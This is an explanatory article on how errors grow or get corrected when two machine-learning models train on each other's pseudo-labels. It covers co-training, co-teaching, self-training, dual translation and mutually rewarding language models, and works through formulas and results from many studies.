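# Error amplification when two models are trained on each other's predictions

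## What is a two-model refinement loop?

A two-model refinement loop, or two-model loop, trains two machine-learning models in turns. One model predicts labels for unlabelled data. The other trains on those predictions, then produces new labels for the first. People use these loops where raw data is plentiful but correct labels are expensive, such as with web pages, recorded speech or text in two languages. The danger is that each model also learns from the other's mistakes.

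A well-known early example is *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998). Blum and Mitchell collected 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to identify course home pages, which made up 22% of the total. They built two classifiers, which are programs that assign each item to a category. One used only the words on the page, and the other used only the words in links pointing to that page.

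Both classifiers started from the same 12 labelled pages, three of them course pages. Blum and Mitchell set 263 pages aside for testing and treated the remaining 776 as unlabelled. At each step, from a random pool of 75 unlabelled pages, each classifier selected the one it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. These pages joined the original 12, with the classifiers' guesses as their labels, and both classifiers trained again on the enlarged set. After 30 steps, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for the same pair trained on the 12 pages alone. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. These are averages over five random splits of a single data set, and Blum and Mitchell called for further experiments.

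### Labels, pseudo-labels and self-training

A label is the answer that goes with anample, here "course page" or "not a course page". Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels, and the loss measures how far off they still are. Held-out data are labelled examples not used in training, like the 263 test pages. They matter because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

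A pseudo-label is a model's prediction that a later stage of training treats as a true label. The term comes from Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), in which a neural network picks the category with the highest output and trains on these choices "as if they were true labels". Unless the designer weights pseudo-labels differently, a wrong one counts as much in training as a right one.

Self-training is the version with one model. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, describe the usual procedure: train a classifier on the labelled examples, let it label part of the unlabelled pool, add those examples to the training set, and train a new classifier. The new classifier minimises a sum of roughly this form:

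average loss on true labels + γ × average loss on pseudo-labels + a penalty on complexity

The number γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. The model labels only part of the pool each time because, as Amini and colleagues explain, labelling all of it at once would produce a classifier no better than the previous one. Usually the model labels the examples it is most confident about, meaning those where its score for one category is well above its scores for the others. A low confidence threshold lets in more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that itself comes from a handful of examples.

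Amini and colleagues treat co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced, as an indirect form of self-training. A model learns from a second model, which learned from the first. A mistake can therefore return to the model that made it if the second model learns it too, and whether that happens depends on how the two models differ.

### The loop step by step

We call the two models *A* and *B*, the set of trusted labelled examples *L*, and the unlabelled pool *U*. Subscripts show the number of rounds completed, so *A*₀ is the starting model, and *A*₁ and *B*₁ are the models after one round.

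1. Train A₀ on the trusted labels in *L*.
2. Use A₀ to predict labels for the examples in *U*.
3. Choose which of these pseudo-labels to keep, usually the most confident ones.
4. Train B₁ on the kept pseudo-labels, normally together with *L*.
5. Use B₁ to label *U* afresh, and choose again which labels to keep.
6. Train A₁ on that selection, again normally with *L*. This completes one round.
7. Return to step 2 with A₁ in place of A₀, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the labels stop changing.

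Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) follow this pattern closely in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*. Their *A* is either a small trainable layer on top of a large language model's outputs or a trainable prompt for such a model, and their *B* is a much smaller language model. They increase the share of the pool that they keep by a fixed amount each round. They can start with few labelled examples or none, because the large model's first guesses are already reasonable.

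Real systems differ from the list in ways that affect what happens to mistakes. The web-page experiment kept every pseudo-label once it was added. Both classifiers also trained on one shared set, so each learned from its own predictions as well as the other's. Lang and colleagues select the pseudo-labels again in every round, so wrong ones can be dropped. Systems also differ in their anchor data, which are examples with trusted labels that researchers either keep in training throughout or set aside for testing. Some loops have very little.

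### Four forms of the loop

Two classifiers can label data for each other, as in the web-page case. In co-training proper, each model works from a different set of features, called a view. Blum and Mitchell proved that the method works under a strong independence assumption about the two views. Later work also pairs models that differ more in design than in data. *LLM-GNN Co-Teaching for Few-Shot Graph Learning* (2026) pairs a language model with a graph neural network, a model built for items connected by links. Each model passes on only the labels it scores most highly, and the other treats them as correct. The models exchange few labels in early rounds and more in later ones, on the assumption that both start out weak.

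**Two networks that choose training examples for each other.** *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side on data in which every example has a label but many labels are wrong. In each small batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on those. Deep networks tend to fit correctly labelled and easy examples first and memorise wrong labels later, so a small loss early in training suggests that the label is right. The method keeps every example at first and reduces the share over the first ten passes through the data. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the share falls to 55%. This schedule runs in the opposite direction to the one for the language model and the graph network because it is meant to limit memorisation late in training, not to compensate for weak models at the start.

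In co-teaching, neither model writes labels, so one model can pass a mistake to the other only through the examples it chooses. A system can also combine model-written labels with co-teaching. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) takes its labels from vision-language models, which process images and text together, and then uses co-teaching to filter them.

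In *Joint Training for Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) start with a Chinese-to-English model and an English-to-Chinese model. Each model translates millions of sentences that exist in only one of the languages, and the resulting pairs become training data for the other model. When the English-to-Chinese model produces a clumsy Chinese sentence, the other model receives that sentence as input and is trained to produce the original English sentence, which a person wrote. Translation errors therefore affect the training inputs more than the target outputs. Zhang and colleagues also keep the real sentence pairs in training at full weight and give each synthetic pair a weight based on the probability that the model assigned to the translation.

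A variant uses scores in place of pseudo-labels. In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) translate a sentence into another language and back. The first translator's reward combines a separate language model's score for how natural the translation is with the probability the second translator assigns to the original sentence given that translation. Neither score directly measures whether the translation preserves the meaning. If one model translates the "bank" of a river as the French word for a financial bank, and the other translates that word back as "bank", the round trip reproduces the original sentence despite the error. Xia and colleagues also gradually removed all the real sentence pairs from training.

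**A problem-writer paired with a solver.** In recent language-model loops, one model writes problems and another tries to solve them. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) describes one such system, R-Zero. Its problem-writer has to produce problems of the right difficulty, and the system keeps only those that the solver gets right at a rate within a fixed band. Unlike web pages or Chinese news articles, these problems come from inside the loop. They also come without answers, so a model's answer has to serve as the label unless a program can check solutions and provide an outside source of truth. *Absolute Zero* (2025) instead uses a single model in both roles, with coding tasks that a computer can verify.

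### Random, systematic and shared errors, and leakage

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. Suppose an annotator makes random errors, mislabeling one web page in twenty regardless of its content. Words such as "homework" will still appear mostly under the right label, and with enough pages a classifier will learn what they indicate.

A systematic error recurs on a particular kind of input. The page classifier might learn from its 12 examples that the word "handouts" indicates a course page, and so mislabel every conference tutorial that has handouts. More data does not help, because more pages will include more tutorials.

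*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compared consistent errors with varied ones by training very small language models on equal amounts of correct and incorrect material. When all the incorrect answers followed one false rule, the models preferred the correct answer in 47% of comparisons, which is about chance. When the errors came from ten different false rules, the figure was 90%. However, each comparison set the correct answer against only one false answer. When all the false variants were considered together, the correct answer held only about 39% of the probability.

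A systematic error can affect only one model, or it can be shared, meaning that both models give the same wrong answer. If links to the conference tutorial contain the conference's name, the link classifier may well label the tutorial correctly, which gives the loop a chance to correct the page classifier. If the links instead read "course notes", both classifiers label the tutorial as a course page, and their agreement looks like evidence that the label is correct.

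Leakage is the influence of an example's existing label on the prediction that is supposed to check or replace it. If a large network has trained on a wrongly labelled page for long enough to memorise it, the network will predict the same wrong label every time it is used to check the page. Han and colleagues compare this to students marking their own exam papers. In the speech-recognition experiments of *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), wrong words from the pseudo-labels appeared in between 10% and 30% of the model's sampled outputs before ordinary training on those labels, and in over 95% afterwards. Passing the examples to a second network helps only if that network has not memorised the same labels. A more direct remedy is cross-fitting, which predicts each example's label with a model that never trained on that example.

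### Origins

The idea of a machine learning from its own output predates modern neural networks. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a device for detecting an unknown signal that used its own decisions in place of a teacher. He showed that it never converges to the best possible detector, though in practical cases it performs almost as well. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the approach to words with two meanings. For "plant", he started with two cue words, "life" and "manufacturing", which labelled 188 of 7,538 occurrences, and let the program find further cues. The program could withdraw a label when later evidence weakened it, and it corrected most of its early mistakes, but he noted that some strong cues could become "entrenched as indicators for the wrong class".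 Blum and Mitchell later described his method as a case of co-training, with the document as one view and the neighbouring words as the other.

### The puzzle

In the web-page experiment, people supplied only 12 labels. Every later label came from those 12, the unlabelled pages and the design of the two classifiers. A program that checks solutions can add new correct information to a problem-writing loop, but this experiment had no such check. The classifiers' combined error still fell by more than half, so they did more than repeat what they had already learned. Lang and colleagues similarly report that models are often more accurate than the pseudo-labels they trained on.

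Repeated labelling can also make the labels worse. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) used self-training to label emotion and emphasis in speech. With 10 passes through the data between labellings, the pseudo-labels stayed reasonably accurate. With 50 passes, the emotion labels became worse than the starting model's, even though nobody had added false labels by hand.

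## How does one wrong label turn into a systematic error?

A single wrong pseudo-label does little harm if the next model fails to learn it. Errors become systematic when that model learns a pattern from the wrong labels and applies it to similar examples, producing more wrong labels of the same kind. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from self-training, where the effect is easiest to isolate. It also applies to two-model loops, because each half of a round is the same operation, in which one model (the labeller) produces pseudo-labels and another (the student) trains on them.

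### Copying the labeller's mistakes

When the page classifier mistakes tutorials with handouts for course pages, the student receives the same wrong label for each of them. If nothing in the training data contradicts these labels, the student lowers its loss by learning that handouts indicate a course page.

Pham, Dai and colleagues showed the effect in *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), using a toy problem with 2,000 points in two crescents. Only three points in each crescent had labels. A small network trained on those six points classified them correctly but failed to separate the crescents. In a typical run, a second network trained on the first network's pseudo-labels misclassified half of the data, including a few of the six labelled points. The results were much better when Pham and colleagues adjusted the first network according to the second network's loss on the true labels.

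Starting again with a new network does not remove copied errors. In *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021) trained networks to outline the left ventricle in heart scans, with only three fully labelled scans. One network outlined the ventricle in the remaining training scans. A new network with random starting weights trained on those outlines, then produced outlines to train the next network. The first retraining raised the overlap with the true outlines from 71.5 to 74.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains soon levelled off and the results then got worse, a pattern also seen in other long loops. Since every network started from scratch, the errors must have passed through the labels.

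Liu and colleagues explain this by writing each prediction as the truth plus an error. On fully labelled images, training pushes the error towards zero, and the remaining errors average out. The other images lack a full set of true labels to correct the prediction, so the average error can settle at a nonzero value. For example, a network might draw every outline slightly too wide, and the next network would then learn the wide outline as correct.

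### Confident mistakes and discarded hard cases

The usual defence is to keep only confident pseudo-labels. FixMatch, a widely used method for classifying images, makes a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image and predicts the copy's class. If the highest class probability reaches a threshold, FixMatch trains the network to predict the same class for a heavily distorted copy. Its successors FlexMatch and FreeMatch adapt the threshold to each class or to the state of training, and *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) builds on all three.

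A threshold removes many wrong labels, but it selects labels by confidence, and a confident label can still be wrong. If the page classifier is very confident that handouts indicate a course page, the mislabelled tutorials pass the threshold. A real course page with unusual wording may fail it, even though the classifier labels the page correctly and the student model could have learned something new from it.

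*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) measured this selection on photographs of clouds, with a threshold of 0.95. The accepted labels were much more accurate than the rejected ones, but they came mostly from easy, distinctive images, and the filter tended to leave out ambiguous scenes with mixed clouds. Adding the accepted labels did not consistently improve two measures that weight all classes equally. The study attributes this mainly to the accepted images containing little new information, and less to wrong labels.

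Stricter filtering can also make an imbalanced set of labels more imbalanced. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, examined CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on a collection with roughly equal numbers of images per class. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number, and raising the confidence threshold could increase the imbalance. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls the theoretical justification for such thresholds heuristic, although they often work in practice.

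In *Combating Confirmation Bias*, Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023) tracked a model's mistakes from one training round to the next. The model matched entries for the same person, place or thing in a Chinese and an English database. It started with 30% of 15,000 known matches, added every pair whose internal representations were closer than a fixed distance, and trained again. Many of the added pairs were wrong from the beginning. The number of correct pairs rose over the rounds, but so did the number of wrong ones, both those that matched one entry to several others and those that matched it to a single incorrect one.

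Ding and colleagues removed the conflicts by requiring one-to-one matches. They also trained several models separately and kept only the pairs that every model proposed, which greatly reduced the remaining errors. But this method can't remove an error that all the models make.

### Memorised labels and confirmation bias

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied what happens when a network memorises wrong labels that it produced itself (pseudo-labels). They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the pseudo-labels after every pass through the data. In the plain version of the method, the network became more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on. This effect, called confirmation bias, makes a model harder to correct later.

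Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to include at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. The second, called mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. The table gives the error rates on validation images.

| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
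| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

For comparison, a network trained on the true labels alone had a test error of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. The comparison is rough, because that network had additional safeguards against overfitting and was evaluated on a different set of images. Still, it suggests that plain pseudo-labelling helped when the starting model was fairly good and did harm when it was poor.

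Pseudo-label accuracy can drop abruptly when there are too few true labels. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran FlexMatch on another two-crescent problem. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but clearly worse with two. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the model corrected few of its wrong labels. Wen and colleagues then briefly added better labels from a separate clustering method, which helped most at the start of training.

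Early mistakes matter so much partly because a hard label, which names a single class, omits how uncertain the labelling model was. Suppose a network gives one of two classes a probability of 51%. Training on that class as a hard label pushes the network's score towards it with a strength of 0.49, which is one minus the probability. Liu and colleagues prefer to minimise entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty. At 51%, that method pushes with a strength of only about 0.01, which leaves time for other training signals to determine the class. However, with three labelled scans and no second branch to guide the network, adding the entropy term lowered the overlap score from 57.4 to 43.0.

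Later work has found the same problem in larger systems. *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports that students repeatedly overfit the labeller's mistakes, which limits improvement between iterations. In reinforcement learning for language models, where training rewards answers that match a label, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of training collapse. Memorised labels are also a source of leakage.

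### How a small excess of one class grows

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example with photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A classifier that always chooses the more probable class labels every new picture "nurse". If the original set had 300 pictures and the classifier adds 300 more, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. The next classifier, trained on the larger set, then assigns "nurse" an even higher probability.

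If two thirds of the pictures in a set show nurses and a model can't tell which ones, its most accurate policy is to label every picture "nurse", which is correct 67% of the time. Labelling a random two thirds of them "nurse" would preserve the proportions, but only 56% of the labels would be correct. Maximising accuracy on each picture therefore distorts the proportions across the whole set.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on images of everyday activities, starting with 20,000 and adding 5,000 per round. In activities where about 70% of the people in the original labels were women, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model had labelled 80% of the new images, and 95% when it had labelled half. In activities where men were the majority, the share of "female" predictions fell below 10%. Because the errors grew in both directions,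 counting "female" predictions across all activities could have missed much of the change.

How much an error grows depends heavily on how the model turns probabilities into outputs. In a further experiment, Taori and Hashimoto had a language model complete sentences for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most probable completion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled from its more probable next words.

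Pseudo-labels can become skewed even when the initial labels are balanced. Wang and colleagues ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class and a balanced unlabelled pool, and the pseudo-labels were still heavily skewed. Because some classes look alike, the method often labelled ships as planes. A student trained on those labels learns to classify some ships as planes, and then mislabels more ships the same way. Wang and colleagues describe such mistakes as "almost impossible to be self-corrected" without intervention. *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also tries to stop overconfident classes from dominating ambiguous ones.

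A simpler version of the problem occurs in linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and a constant offset. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) shows that when classes are unequal in size, the weights and the offset can drift far out of proportion to each other over many iterations. Keeping the offset at its initial value and moving only gradually from probabilities to hard labels brought performance close to that of training on true labels.

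### A simple calculation

The following is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let *b* be the systematic error, measured as the share of examples that the labeller gets wrong in a consistent way. After the student trains on its labels, the error is

b(next) = w·c·b + d

Here *w* is the weight of pseudo-labels in training, from 0 to 1, *c* is the share of the labeller's error that the student reproduces, and *d* is the systematic error the student would add even if the labeller made none. If *w·c* is below 1, the error approaches d/(1 − w·c).

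Suppose the student reproduces 90% of the error and adds 0.02 of its own, so *c* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.02. The starting error is also 0.02.

| Number of retrainings | Pseudo-labels only (w = 1) | Half the weight on true labels (w = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.036 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.036 |

Each student in this example drops a tenth of the error it inherits, but it passes on the rest and adds a little of its own, so the total still grows tenfold when *w* = 1. If *w* = 1 and *c* is above 1, as when a majority of nurses becomes a unanimous prediction, the formula has no limit and the error grows until it affects every example it can.

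Two theoretical results have a similar form. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) bound the error of a model trained once on true labels and pseudo-labels together. The bound is the labeller's error multiplied by the share of the data that is pseudo-labelled, plus a term for labels that leave the class undecided and a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. This corresponds to *c* = 1, with the last two terms in place of *d*.

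Taori and Hashimoto consider many rounds, each with *m* new human labels and *k* new model labels. If a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total amplification stays below δ·(m + k)/m. This bound equals the limit of the recursion for *c* = 1, *d* = δ and *w* = k/(m + k). It is 5δ when models supply 80% of the labels and 2δ when they supply 50%. For the activity images, the first model's error was so large that the bound soon passed 100% and was no longer informative.

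The practical effect of *w* depends on the number of true labels and the length of training. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (Martí i Rabadán, Bujwid and colleagues, 2022) compared showing labeled images more often with drawing all images equally often. With 40 true labels, accuracy was 83.4% with the extra repeats and 73.9% without them, though results varied widely between runs. The advantage disappeared with 4,000 labels, or with six times as much training on the 40. Including some true labels was still useful late in training, because they kept errors from accumulating.

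Setting *w* too low can increase the error. When Arazo and colleagues raised the minimum number of true labels per batch of 100 from 16 to 64, the error with 500 labels rose from 13.68% to 19.40%. A model that relies too heavily on a few labelled examples loses much of the benefit of the unlabelled data. In the formula, lowering *w* can raise *d*.

With two models, the error passes through two students in each round. If the students multiply it by c_A and c_B, the old error is multiplied by w²·c_A·c_B per round. For example, if w = 1, A halves the error (c_A = 0.5) and B amplifies it by a factor of 1.2 (c_B = 1.2), the product is 0.6 and the old error shrinks by 40% per round. If each model also adds 0.02 of new error, the errors settle at 0.075 for A and 0.11 for B. If B trained on its own labels instead, its error would exceed 0.6 after ten retrainings.

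This calculation treats *c* as fixed. In a real loop, *A* can halve the error only while its predictions have some basis independent of *B*'s, and that basis may weaken as the two models become more alike.

### Why average accuracy can hide amplification

Taori and Hashimoto's longest experiment used CIFAR-style images, half of them dogs. The training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share of predictions that were "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points and overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it labelled half of them, the "dog" share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4. The increase in bias was small, but anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed it.

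Accuracy improved because the training set became ten times larger. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of feedback, Taori and Hashimoto cut the training set back to 50,000 images at every round. The dog bias then grew more, because the extra data had been offsetting part of the damage from the feedback.

An average can also hide a larger drop in accuracy. Suppose 90% of a pool is ordinary cases and the rest are unusual. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on the ordinary cases but falls from 60% to 40% on the unusual ones, overall accuracy still rises from 78% to 85%. In the next round, the labeller mislabels most of the unusual cases.

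Zhu and colleagues found this kind of divergence in experiments. They divided each group's gain from using unlabelled data by the gain it would have had if all the data had true labels. A result of 100% means the pseudo-labels were as good as true ones, and a negative result means they reduced accuracy. Groups that started with higher accuracy generally benefited more, because their pseudo-labels were better.

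Zhu and colleagues ran one test on detecting toxic comments with 400 labelled examples, grouping the comments by toxicity and by the racial identity they mentioned. Five of the eight groups gained between 22% and 29% of the possible improvement. The other three lost accuracy, with results between −8% and −14%. Balancing the groups in both the labelled and the unlabelled data left only one group with a loss. With balanced groups and 800 labelled examples, all eight gained, though the gains ranged from 4% to 25%.

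## When does a second model correct the first?

A second model can correct the first if it processes the data differently enough. The first model's mistakes then act like random noise in the second model's training labels, and this noise averages out with more data.

### Why independent errors look like random noise

Suppose the page classifier has learned one crude rule from its 12 examples: a page with the word "handouts" is a course page, and any other page is not. The numbers here are invented, apart from the 22% share of course pages. Say "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and 60% of those are course pages. The rule finds only 27% of the course pages and mislabels 5% of other pages as course pages.

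The link classifier trains on these labels but uses only the words in the links. Suppose a conference tutorial with handouts has the same kinds of links as any other page outside the course category. Then any link wording that leads to course pages is labeled "course page" 27% of the time, and any wording that leads to other pages is labeled that way 5% of the time. Both rates are low, but they differ, so with enough pages the link classifier can tell the two groups of wordings apart. It has no false pattern to learn, because no wording is unusually common among the mistakes.

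In the earlier example of a shared error, the tutorials' links usually read "course notes" instead. Those words then come with the wrong label much more than 5% of the time, and the link classifier learns the mistake.

Conditional independence separates these two cases. It requires that, once we know whether a page is a course page, the page's text gives no further information about its link text. Page text and link text can still be related overall, since both reflect what the page is about.

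### What Blum and Mitchell proved

Besides conditional independence, Blum and Mitchell assumed sufficiency, which means that either view alone is enough to determine the correct label. They also assumed that the second model can learn from randomly mislabelled examples. The first model only needs to be "weakly useful", which means that it flags a reasonable share of the examples and that truly positive examples are more common among those than in the data as a whole. Under these assumptions, the second model can reach any desired accuracy by training on the first model's guesses, given enough unlabelled data.

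The proof treats the first model's guesses as noisy labels for the second view. Let α be the share of true positives that the first model misses and β the share of true negatives that it wrongly flags. If *r* is the share of positives in the data, *f* the share of examples flagged, and *q* the share of flagged examples that are really positive, then

α + β = 1 − f(q − r) / (r(1 − r))

Because the model is weakly useful, *q* is larger than *r* and the sum is below 1. In the "handouts" example, α is 0.73 and β is 0.05.

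Even a miss rate of 73% can be workable, because Blum and Mitchell showed that randomly flipping some labels can make the two error rates equal. Here, that means changing about 40% of the "not a course page" labels to "course page". About 43% of the labels in each class are then wrong, so the correct label has a narrow majority for every link wording.

Learning from randomly wrong labels requires a much larger sample. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, use a standard bound in which the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where *e* is the share of labels that are randomly wrong. This factor is about 3 when 20% of labels are wrong and more than 50 when 43% are. Such an increase may be practical when the extra examples need no human labels.

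Blum and Mitchell had doubts about the independence assumption. They found it somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people usually write a page and the links to it. But if it held exactly, only four labellings of the data would be consistent across both views: the correct one, its reverse, and the two that give every page the same label. A slight hint would be enough to choose among them, which seems too easy for a real task.

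### Expansion, a weaker condition

Independence is such a strong assumption that one pass of labelling is enough, but co-training in practice takes many rounds. In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang looked for a condition that explains why repetition helps. If each view alone is enough to determine the label, a label can spread from a page to its link wording, then to other pages with the same link wording, and so on. Their condition, expansion, ensures that labels keep spreading.

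They consider only the positive examples, here the course pages, and the set of pages about which each model is confident. The data are ε-expanding if, for any two such sets,

P(exactly one model is confident) ≥ ε × the smaller of P(both are confident) and P(neither is confident)

For example, if ε is 0.1 and both models are confident about 20% of the course pages, exactly one model must be confident about at least another 2%. The confident model's predictions on those pages can give the other model new information, and without such pages the loop stops making progress.

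Views can be strongly dependent and still satisfy the expansion condition. In one example, the first view is a list of *d* numbers, and the second is the same list with one randomly chosen number redrawn. In another, page texts and link texts each fall into clusters, and each page-text cluster is connected to only three link-text clusters. Independence would require every course-page text cluster to be connected to every course-page link cluster, whereas expansion only requires the connections to reach the whole class eventually. Weaker expansion slows progress, and the number of rounds in the proof grows as 1/ε.

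In return, Balcan and colleagues need a much stronger assumption about the models, which must never be "confident but wrong". A model that draws the smallest possible box around its positive examples can satisfy this assumption if the true category is also a box. The networks in the previous section violate it because they became more certain of their own mistakes.

Balcan and colleagues simulated imperfect data, with 5,000 clusters per class in each view and between 0.1% and 10% of the connections leading to the wrong class. Correct labels spread exponentially at first, and wrong labels did the same after a delay. With equally large classes, their approximate analysis predicts that accuracy peaks when the share of positives labelled correctly and the share of negatives labelled wrongly add up to 100%, and that further rounds lower it. The simulations roughly matched this prediction.

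### How often real data meet the conditions

Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, measured how closely data met Blum and Mitchell's two conditions. For sufficiency, they trained classifiers on a fully labelled dataset, using each view alone and both together, and recorded how far accuracy fell short of 100%. For independence, they tested how much better than guessing a classifier could predict a feature in one view from the other view, among examples of a single class. The web-page data came fairly close to meeting both, with a shortfall of 0.12 and a dependence of 0.15.

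Most datasets don't come with two natural views. Du and colleagues took 30 standard datasets and split the features of each into two random halves, in 20 ways. Compared with training on the few labelled examples alone, co-training was significantly better on 5 datasets and worse on 8, with no clear difference on the other 17. Co-training always helped when the shortfall was below 0.08 and the dependence below 0.22, but every split that met those limits came from two datasets.

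One of the two data sets consisted of breast cancer records in which any single feature predicted the class with at least 79% accuracy, so even a random half of the features was informative. On a set of chess endgames, where most single features predicted the class correctly only about 55% of the time, co-training lost with all 20 splits.

Splitting the features into random halves is a harsh test of co-training. When Du and colleagues used the full set of labels to search for better splits, co-training won on 13 datasets and lost on one. But anyone who has all the labels doesn't need co-training. When they searched using only the small labelled sets, co-training won on 8 and lost on 5, and they concluded that small samples can't reliably show whether the conditions for co-training hold.

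Two models can also differ usefully because they use different learning algorithms. Wang and Zhou analysed loops of this kind, in which both models may see the same features. Their bound guarantees, with high probability, an improvement in the first round if each retrained model disagrees with its labeller often enough. The rate of disagreement must exceed the labeller's error rate plus half the student's starting error rate. If the labeller is wrong on 15% of examples and the student started at 20%, they must disagree on more than 25%. If the models never disagree, the loop is self-training. In *Co-Training with Insufficient Views*, Wang and Zhou also relaxed the sufficiency condition and proved that co-training can still help if the two views are diverse enough.

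Some more recent theory returns to the original assumptions. Pan and Woodard (2025), in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, study models that work from different kinds of data, such as text and images. They assume that each view is sufficient, that the views are conditionally independent, and that confident pseudo-labels are correct with high probability. By their theorem, the larger of the two error rates shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor.

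That conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality used to derive it, which bounds each model's new error by a weighted average of the two old errors plus a small constant. Suppose the errors are 30% and 10%, the weights are equal and the constant is zero. The inequality allows both errors to be 20% after one round and to stay there indefinitely, but the theorem's upper limits are 15% after one round and 7.5% after two. A bound based on an average can show that the weaker model reaches the level of the stronger one, but it can't show that both keep improving.

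### Two language models that reward each other

In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models that solve problems without an answer key. The models differ in their architecture and original training data, and these differences take the place of separate views. Both models write several solutions to each problem. The most common final answer from model *B* becomes the pseudo-label for model *A*, and vice versa. Each of *A*'s solutions earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label from *B* and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. If all of a model's solutions earn the same reward, that model doesn't change.

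In the self-rewarding version, which they use for comparison, a model's own majority answer serves as its pseudo-label. To compare the two, Yang and colleagues consider a single problem and let *p* be the probability that a model gives the right answer. They treat all wrong answers as one. The model writes an odd number *K* of solutions, of which *C* are right. Averaged over many small updates, a model that rewards itself follows

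dp/dt = η·p(1 − p)·E[sign(C − K/2)·√(C(K − C))/K]

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over possible values of *C*. The sign is positive when the majority is right and negative when it is wrong. *p* rises to 1 if it starts above 1/2 and falls to 0 if it starts below 1/2, so the model becomes certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start.

For a pair, the equations become

dp_A/dt = s(p_A)·m(p_B)

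dp_B/dt = s(p_B)·m(p_A)

The factor *s*(*p*) = η·p(1 − p)·E[√(C(K − C))/K] is always positive and determines how fast a model changes. It is largest at *p* = 1/2 and shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The factor *m*(*p*) is twice the probability that a majority vote is right, minus 1, so it is positive only when *p* is above 1/2. The direction *A* moves in therefore depends only on *B*.

Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge on the right answer if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and on the wrong answer if it starts below 1. The boundary is at 1 because a model at 0.3 pushes its partner towards the wrong answer as hard as a model at 0.7 pushes its partner towards the right one, and the two models change at the same speed. If the probabilities add up to 1, the changes cancel and the sum stays at 1.

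### A rescue and a failure

Suppose *A* solves a problem with probability 0.9 and *B* with probability 0.2. If each model is rewarded according to its own majority vote, *A* converges on the right answer and *B* on the wrong one. If each is rewarded according to the other's vote, *A*'s accuracy falls at first while *B*'s rises. With three solutions per problem, *B* initially rises almost four times as fast as *A* falls, because *A* is nearly certain and so changes slowly, and its majority vote is almost always right. By the time *B* reaches 0.5, *A* has fallen only to about 0.86, and from there both rise to 1.

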